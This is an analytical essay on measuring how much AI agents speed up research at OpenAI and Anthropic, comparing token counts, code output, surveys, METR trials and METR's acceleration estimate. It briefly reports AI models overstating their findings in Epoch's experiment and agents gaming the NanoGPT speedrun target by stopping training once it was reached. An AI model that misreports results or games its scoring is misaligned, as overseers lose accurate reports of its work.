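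If half of OpenAI's compute goes to R&D, agents use about 1.5% of R&D compute in the middle case and 10% in the high case. The estimate covers only the tokens that agents read and write. It leaves out the experiments they start, agent use that OpenAI's tracking misses, and anything after August.

A share this small would be nearly impossible to detect from outside. In the middle case, a tenfold increase in agent use would add less than 7% to OpenAI's compute needs, which is well within the uncertainty of Epoch's estimate of the company's total compute (28% below the median to 26% above it). OpenAI could also free up the extra capacity by running fewer experiments, which would leave the total unchanged.

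The same numbers imply a limit on how much agents' use of compute can grow. In the middle case, agents would use all of OpenAI's R&D compute if their use grew about 70-fold. If it doubled every month, as Epoch estimated for researchers' use of coding agents, that would take around six months, assuming that OpenAI's R&D compute and the compute needed per token stayed the same. OpenAI can buy more chips and reduce the compute needed per token, but probably not fast enough to sustain monthly doubling for a year.

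## How much faster does research go for a given amount of AI use?

A lab that ran ten times as many agents would not do research ten times as fast, because agents speed up only part of the work. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much a large rise in AI use speeds up research. Some start from the amount of code, others from staff productivity or money spent.

### The limit set by work AI does not speed up

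Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up only part of the work. If agents did a share *p* of the work instantly, and each result still needed the same mix of code and other work, output could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). The limit is 2 when *p* is 50%, 5 when it is 80% and 10 when it is 90%.

The limit on research speed rises slowly at first and then very quickly as AI takes over more of the work. Eliminating the first 10% of the work raises the limit by only 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Usage data are a poor guide to how much of the work a lab has eliminated, because the last tasks that people hand over, such as deciding which experiments to drop, may need very few tokens.

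The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the mix of work is fixed. A researcher who can easily get plenty of code could use it to replace some of the other work. For instance, she could have agents build five designs and compare the results instead of thinking for a day about which is best. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and high for close substitutes, like butter and margarine.

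### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa worked out what researcher uplift would follow from the eightfold rise in code per person that Anthropic had reported. His simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI helped them. If code output rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift *U* is:

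*U* = *M*^β

Kwa assumes that β was 50%, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Cobb–Douglas fixes σ at 1. To try other values, Kwa used a more general formula, in which *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding:

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

*M* = *g*^σ ÷ *U*^(σ − 1)

With *M* at 8 and β at 50%, each value of σ gives one solution for *g* and *U*.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
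|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the coding speed-up has to be consistent with the eightfold figure in either case. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved most of their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could explain so much code. A modest speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, since researchers must then be coding nearly all day.

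With a strictly fixed mix, code output could not have more than doubled. Kwa therefore rejects a fixed mix and also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible. But his reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. A sceptic could keep the fixed mix and conclude that much of the new code contributes nothing.

The answer is also stable partly by luck. σ barely affects the result when *M* is near 7.4 (*e*²), and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close. If code output had risen 20-fold, the equations would give an uplift of 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and 6.0 with σ at 2. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times, so the method could soon become much less precise.

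The uplift estimate depends far more on the share of time researchers spent coding than on σ. If coding took a third of their time, the Cobb–Douglas uplift is 2, and if it took two-thirds, the uplift is 4. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a more thorough analysis would vary it. Good records of how researchers spent their time before coding agents existed would improve the estimate more than a better count of code.

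Kwa also considers whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code (for example, twofold when low-stakes code is eightfold), the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, the ten developers with suitable data wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If we take 1.83 as a rough middle value, Anthropic's real increase would be 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Most of Anthropic's code was already AI-written when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones.

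The estimate would fall further if some of the code were barely useful, or if staff wrote some of it because they enjoy working with agents. But all these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's overall guess for coding agents alone is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

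An uplift of about 2 seems well supported if β was near 50%, but the case for 2.5 or more depends on how much of the extra code is useful for research. Anthropic's total also includes product code, and product engineers may have gained more from agents than researchers have.

Even if every line of code were equally valuable, the code figures would exaggerate the growth in uplift. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, code per person more than tripled, while the uplift in the Cobb–Douglas model rose by about 80%, from 1.6 to 2.8.

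### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also needs compute, which agents don't supply. Kwa's rule of thumb for combining labour and compute comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, who proposed it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is a multiplier on staff speed. A value of 4 means that AI helps as much as if everyone had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research.

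If labour rises fourfold and compute stays the same, R&D speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible values for labour, which would give speedups of about 1.5 and 2.6.

| Labour exponent | R&D progress with fourfold labour | Labour needed to double R&D progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |
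| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times |

The same staff productivity could therefore mean a moderate speed-up or a dramatic one, and no amount of token data would settle which.

R&D progress here means better methods, but AI systems also improve because labs train them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs. Faster research speeds up only the progress from better methods, so quadrupling labour makes overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). Doubling the pace of overall progress would take about 5.3 times as much labour.

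Combining the two models shows that a large increase in AI use can produce a much smaller increase in the speed of AI progress. Eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.83, which makes R&D 1.77 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.5 times as fast. Each step relies on a guessed exponent or share.

Research can speed up a lot even if AI contributes only modestly, because compute is growing too. Kwa reports that compute is tripling every year, which by itself raises the input to research by a factor of about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would run at about five times today's rate, with AI contributing only a factor of two. But the formula describes research effort at a given moment, and the same effort yields less as easy discoveries run out.

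### How far does compute limit research?

Under Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. But extra ideas may become useless beyond some point because nobody can test them. This is the task-limit argument again, with experiments as the part that AI can't speed up. Suppose labour and compute have the same weights as in his formula but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With compute fixed, progress is then 1 ÷ (0.55/*L* + 0.45), which can't exceed about 2.2 however large *L* gets.

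| Labour | Progress, Greenblatt's formula | Progress, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 0.47 times | 0.38 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.25 times | 1.22 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 40 times | 7.6 times | 2.2 times |

The two models are almost impossible to tell apart at low levels of uplift, but their forecasts differ greatly for a lab with thousands of capable agents. Measurements from early automation therefore can't show whether compute will later stop the acceleration.

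In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that labour matters. They imagine a lab with the same total compute as a current one but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This is a good objection to the view that labour hardly matters. But it doesn't rule out compute being a hard limit, because the slow lab would do even worse in that case, as the first row of the table shows.

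Historical evidence suggests that many discoveries need little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each from the original paper. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, trained each of their models on a single machine with eight chips.

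But Barnett's method counts only published experiments, and the failed ones may have used much more compute. It also leaves out most of the later checks that an idea still helps in a very large model. Anthropic says compute is a key ingredient because of these checks.

Compute requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, Barnett found that the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If a lab's compute triples each year and a typical discovery needs 2.5 times as much as the year before, the lab has enough for only 1.2 times as many discoveries.

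Evidence from people doing the work points both ways. A leading contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, told METR: "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Someone testing changes to a frontier model might well say the opposite. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself repeatedly.)

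Compute limits research, but the evidence is consistent with anything from Greenblatt's formula to a fairly hard ceiling. Uncertainty about how strong the limit is makes up a bigger obstacle to predicting the pace of research than uncertainty about how many tokens the agents use.

### Why staff surveys are a weak shortcut

Asking staff how much AI helps them avoids having to infer uplift from code. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic wrote that technical staff estimated they were about 4x as productive as they would be without AI. This was the geometric mean of answers that varied widely. Two months earlier, the average for Opus 4.6 was 2.5x, as Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

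Greenblatt's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic knows what "productivity uplift" meant in the survey. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having everyone work four times as fast, or that this month's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI doesn't help with, and in the other 20 her agents do work that would have taken her 140 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 160 hours, so she reports a fourfold gain. But if 100 of those 140 hours would have gone into dashboards and extra checks worth a tenth as much per hour as her usual work, the week was worth only 20 + 40 + 10 = 70 hours of her usual work. Her real gain is then 1.75-fold.

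Greenblatt also argues that a true fourfold uplift would cut his median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. His own low-confidence guess in April was an uplift of 1.55x, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

Anthropic wrote that the fourfold gain meant less than a doubling of overall progress, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt strongly doubts this, because by his formula a 40-fold uplift would make R&D 7.6 times as fast. Getting Anthropic's answer would require lowering the labour exponent to about 0.2 or assuming that compute is a hard limit. The simplest explanation may be that the survey figure doesn't measure uplift as he defines it, so a survey answer of 40 might correspond to a true uplift of about 5. He wants Anthropic to publish its model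 or let outsiders review it.

Later evidence also conflicts with Greenblatt's forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, whereas METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was about 2. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded, Greenblatt's formula would imply an uplift of about 4.2. Uplift may therefore have risen far above his April guess by October, but his formula may instead give labour too little weight, or METR's estimate may be too high. The survey's fourfold figure could be about right for the autumn even if it was wrong in April.

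Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The reported gain is therefore much smaller when the question is about value instead of speed.

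The lower figures may still be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

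METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends surveys that define value carefully and ask managers or productivity researchers. Repeating the same questions every few months would also help, although people's optimism can change when a new model arrives.

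### What trials with developers found

The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is a METR trial from the first half of 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

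This result describes tools that are now very old, though people still cite it. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore left out some of the tasks on which AI helped most. Participants also found it hard to record their time when they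 worked on something else while an agent ran.

By February, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its trial couldn't show by how much. Kwa treats developers' refusals to work without AI as a sign of large uplift. The refusals do suggest that people value the tools, but someone might refuse simply because working without AI is less pleasant.

A newer design gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back the best tasks. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

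The 1.8 figure compares two models, so the total uplift over using no AI could be much larger. It also measures the speed-up in human working time on a task with a clear score, and the gain might be much smaller on research where people have to decide what to aim for.

### What people and agents achieve per dollar

Neither surveys nor trials show how much progress an extra dollar of agent time buys. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on a given problem. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets because they find the easy improvements cheaply. Above the horizon, people make more progress for the same money.

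METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. Interviews with two top contributors, along with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

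METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and started them from a record set in March 2026. It rechecked the results because random variation in training times can look like progress, and found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made none. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, with an improvement of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and an improvement of about 1%.

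At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would buy an improvement of about 4%, well over twice the improvement Opus 4.8 achieved. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, whereas the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, but that a cheaper one would not have raised the maximum improvement by much.

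The scores also overstate how useful some of the improvements were. The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5. Some of the rejected changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached it. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models.

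The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The ranking of the two best models also depends on this estimate, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead at the lowest cost. The more reliable finding is that agents make most of their gains early and then slow down.

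Because of that shape, the same token count could reflect different amounts of progress. A researcher who spends $7,000 of agent time on one problem may get almost nothing for much of the money, while spreading it over 20 problems may keep each one in the range where agents are cheaper than people. METR tested agents working alone, however, and a person who redirected them when they got stuck might get much more from the same budget.

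The July results are already out of date. METR (2026) included a constrained version of the competition, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on this speedrun.

If agents improve until their returns fall no faster than people's, the two curves will never cross and there will be no horizon. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions. Spending on agents would then be a much better guide to progress than it is now, because each extra dollar would keep buying improvements that a lab could otherwise get only from people.

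## Do the usage figures agree with independent tests?

Formulas like Kwa's turn figures on AI use into a predicted speed-up. Checking that prediction requires a measure of progress that isn't based on usage data. METR made one at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Most measures of AI use rose by much more than that. Other researchers gave agents a research problem to solve alone, and the agents did badly except where the goal was easy to score.

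### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public case depends largely on one index.

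That index is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, as Todd explains, and Anthropic's probably draws on a larger set of internal tests with more coding and agent tasks. Combining many tests helps because models quickly reach the top of any single one, but the benefit is limited because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, as METR notes. METR has the same problem with its own tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models' AI R&D skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

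METR compared how fast AECI scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate for Anthropic | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| AECI, range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
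| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. The confidence interval covers only the scatter of scores around the chosen trend lines, so the figure is less secure than the interval suggests. An analyst who made other choices could get 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement concerns "well-specified tasks", and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

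The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including those competitors distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better estimate. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

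Other figures suggest roughly the same pace. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But 1.97 and 1.9 both come from Anthropic's internal numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

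### A jump, a delayed catch-up or a steady acceleration?

METR's main estimate is that scores have risen at a constant rate since October 2025, faster than before. Usage climbed throughout the year, so if more AI use meant faster research, one might expect the scores to keep accelerating. However, the scores are few and noisy enough that several other trends would also fit them.

Progress may have jumped when Anthropic built Mythos Preview. Todd calculated in the spring that the model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the unreleased models that METR added rule that out. Those models raised the estimate from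 about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. The slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change in slope came ten weeks after the jump. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That would fit the growth in usage better than a single straight line does, although the chart isn't enough to confirm it.

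The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more serious challenge in a response to METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length, and nobody credits coding agents, which were not good enough then. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each lab therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have been late in getting the full benefit of the same technique.

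This comparison makes it hard to infer progress from token counts. Token usage by OpenAI's median researcher rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, yet nostalgebraist finds no second bend in OpenAI's scores. Some of the effect may not show up in the scores yet, because a new method must first be used in a training run and the resulting model released. METR's view is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, since METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The two disagree about what has kept the pace up since then.

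Cotra offers a reason why AI help could keep growing while scores rise at a steady rate. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. Hiring has not sped up to match the new pace of research, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain that pace.

Cotra's arithmetic resembles Greenblatt's. For better methods alone to double overall progress, researchers have to find them two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding them, and compute for experiments stays on its earlier trend, researchers must become four to nine times as productive, the square of that speedup. Diminishing returns raise the required productivity gain to perhaps tenfold by now. Cotra stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, but it is close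 to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from their internal models.

On this account, a large rise in usage with only a modest acceleration in progress doesn't mean the extra usage was wasted. A lab's agents could do twice as much useful work while its scores kept rising at the same rate, because the problems had become harder.

### Why METR and Tadepalli credit AI with different shares

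METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the judgement. The researchers METR quotes did not all agree on the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

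Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but puts AI's share below half. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula for combining labour and compute, and runs like this:

1. AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, so they have *K* times as many ideas ready to test.
2. Ideas are worth little without processors to test them on. A lab that allocates its money sensibly will therefore expand its R&D compute too, and under the formula the best response is to expand it by the same factor *K*.
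3. The pace of research rises by *K*^0.55 from labour and by *K*^0.45 from compute, which multiply to *K*.
4. Measured by these exponents, AI earns 55% of the credit for the combined increase and the added compute earns 45%.

Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, leaving 20% for everything else. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, has the same figures.

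A case in which *K* is 2 shows where the two attributions part. "Twice" here means twice what the earlier trend would have given.

| | Researcher productivity | R&D compute | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI help without added compute | 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Added compute without AI help | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If AI had been no use for research, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra compute, and the pace would have stayed at 1. By this comparison, AI is responsible for the whole increase. But if a regulator held R&D compute to its old trend while the agents kept working, the pace would drop from 2 to 1.46, so the compute also matters a great deal. METR may have been making a comparison like the first, which Barlark reports Tadepalli considers the charitable reading. In that case, the 80% and 44% figures could both be consistent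 with the same account of events at Anthropic.

The choice matters because each number supports a different forecast. Tadepalli concludes that the lower share strengthens the case for regulations that restrict R&D compute. The choice also affects how large an uplift in researchers' productivity the acceleration implies. Cotra's estimate of a four- to ninefold uplift assumes that compute for experiments stayed on trend. If compute rose in step with productivity, as Tadepalli argues, a two- to threefold uplift would produce the same acceleration. Kwa's estimate from the code figures, about 2.5, falls within that lower range, while the staff's informal estimate of 12 is closer to Cotra's.

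It is also disputed whether Anthropic's R&D compute outgrew its old trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that leaves out the compute used for experiments. On experiments, Barlark reports that METR wrote only that it saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, which would also be true of a company that could buy more compute. One of the interviewed researchers described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", and a lab in that situation would want more processors.

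Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. If compute gets more expensive as a lab buys more, the lab will buy less of it and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Barlark calculates that AI's share would reach 80% if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, and the formula gives a similar figure (2.4). The share would also reach 80% if, after a year, Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal increase in compute. Tadepalli finds that implausible because the company presumably argues about compute every month.

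A rough check against the public accounts favours METR. You's figure for Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023 is $433 million, and the company's prospectus gives $7.33 billion for 2025, so spending grew about 4.1-fold a year. Spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 implies growth of 4.5-fold to 5-fold a year since 2025, which would put the company only 10% to 20% above its old trend. By Greenblatt's formula, an excess of that size raises the pace by less than 10%. Tadepalli's explanation requires R&D compute to be 70% to 100% above trend.

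Prices support the same conclusion. Google's deal with SpaceX implies a price about three times the 2025 rental price for the same computing power. If Anthropic paid a similar price for its newest capacity, its extra spending bought fewer chips than the totals suggest, and the marginal cost of compute rose steeply.

But total spending is a crude substitute for R&D compute. R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and more than half in the first half of 2026, so there is no sign of a big shift towards research, but the company could have moved processors from long training runs to experiments without changing the total. Better data could settle this part of the dispute:

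- Monthly compute for experiments, back to early 2024 and separate from final training runs, would show whether it left its old trend and when. If it rose after agents became useful, Tadepalli's mechanism is at work. If it didn't rise faster than before, it can't explain the acceleration.
- Records of how long experiments waited for processors would show whether researchers had more ideas than they could test.
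- Headcount by month would show how much hiring contributed, which both attributions leave in the remaining 20%.
- Results from teams that received extra processors, compared with similar teams that did not, would replace the guessed exponents with a measured effect.

Anthropic has published its compute allocation for only one week in July, which is too short a period to show a change in trend. METR saw training compute in more detail, so it may already know some of the answers.

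Even with complete data, both attributions would treat better methods and larger training runs as separable, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to doubt that they are. Many measured efficiency gains might come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, so a lab that only trained bigger models would appear to have found better methods. Epoch also suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

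### What agents achieve when they work alone

Experiments in 2026 suggest that agents mostly could not do AI research by themselves, at least when the research was open-ended. If they could, the volume of their work would be a fairly direct measure of research done.

In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as an improved one that researchers had recently found. Neither model had seen the human method, and each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent such methods.

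In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions reviewed and rejected both results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), an Anthropic paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reports the opposite result. Agents acted as alignment researchers and tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

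The difference is probably that the failures were "well-characterized", as the title says. Someone had already worked out how to measure each one, so an agent could try a fix, check the score and try again. Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones also had a clear measure of success, and agents did very well there too. A score alone isn't enough, though. Epoch's problem also had a measurable target, but reaching it took a new idea and expensive training runs, and trying one small change after another is slow and mostly fruitless on a problem like that.

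Usage records would not distinguish these cases. The agents in Epoch's experiment used a lot of tokens, ran for a long time and launched many experiments. A lab's logs would have recorded all of this as research activity, and a reader who trusted the write-ups would have counted some of it as success.

METR's findings inside Anthropic are consistent with this. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". AI could still have caused most of a twofold acceleration, because a tool that does a job poorly on its own can help a skilled person do it much faster. Fable 5 managed only 2% of the human gain in Epoch's experiment, but people using it in METR's pilot worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. The tasks were different, since speeding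 up a script is much easier to break into small steps than inventing a training method. Still, a test of agents alone sets a lower limit on how much AI contributes at a lab, where people choose the problem and stop failing attempts early.

### Which usage measures kept pace with progress

The figures below come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but METR measured acceleration only at Anthropic. OpenAI may have sped up more or less than Anthropic did.

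| Measure | Lab | Change | Compared with a pace of about 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, median researcher | OpenAI | 56-fold, November 2025 to June 2026 | Rose far more |
| Value at API prices, median researcher | OpenAI | About 12-fold, April to August 2026 | Rose far more |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI | Below 1 to 5.7, May to autumn 2026 | Rose far more |
| Merged code per person | Anthropic | 8-fold, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Rose about four times as much |
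| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Anthropic | 2.5-fold in February, 4-fold in April, about 12-fold by autumn | Rose more |
| Share of R&D tasks that AI leads | Anthropic | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Rose later |
| Compute spending | Anthropic | About 4-fold a year, little faster than before | Hardly sped up |

None of these measures rose by a factor close to that of the pace of progress, and token counts differ the most. If OpenAI had accelerated by the same 1.9 times as Anthropic, each doubling of its median researcher's tokens would have coincided with a pace only about 12% faster. Each doubling of code per person at Anthropic coincided with a pace about 24% faster. These are correlations over one short period, and using them to predict the effect of the next doubling assumes that tokens or code caused the change.

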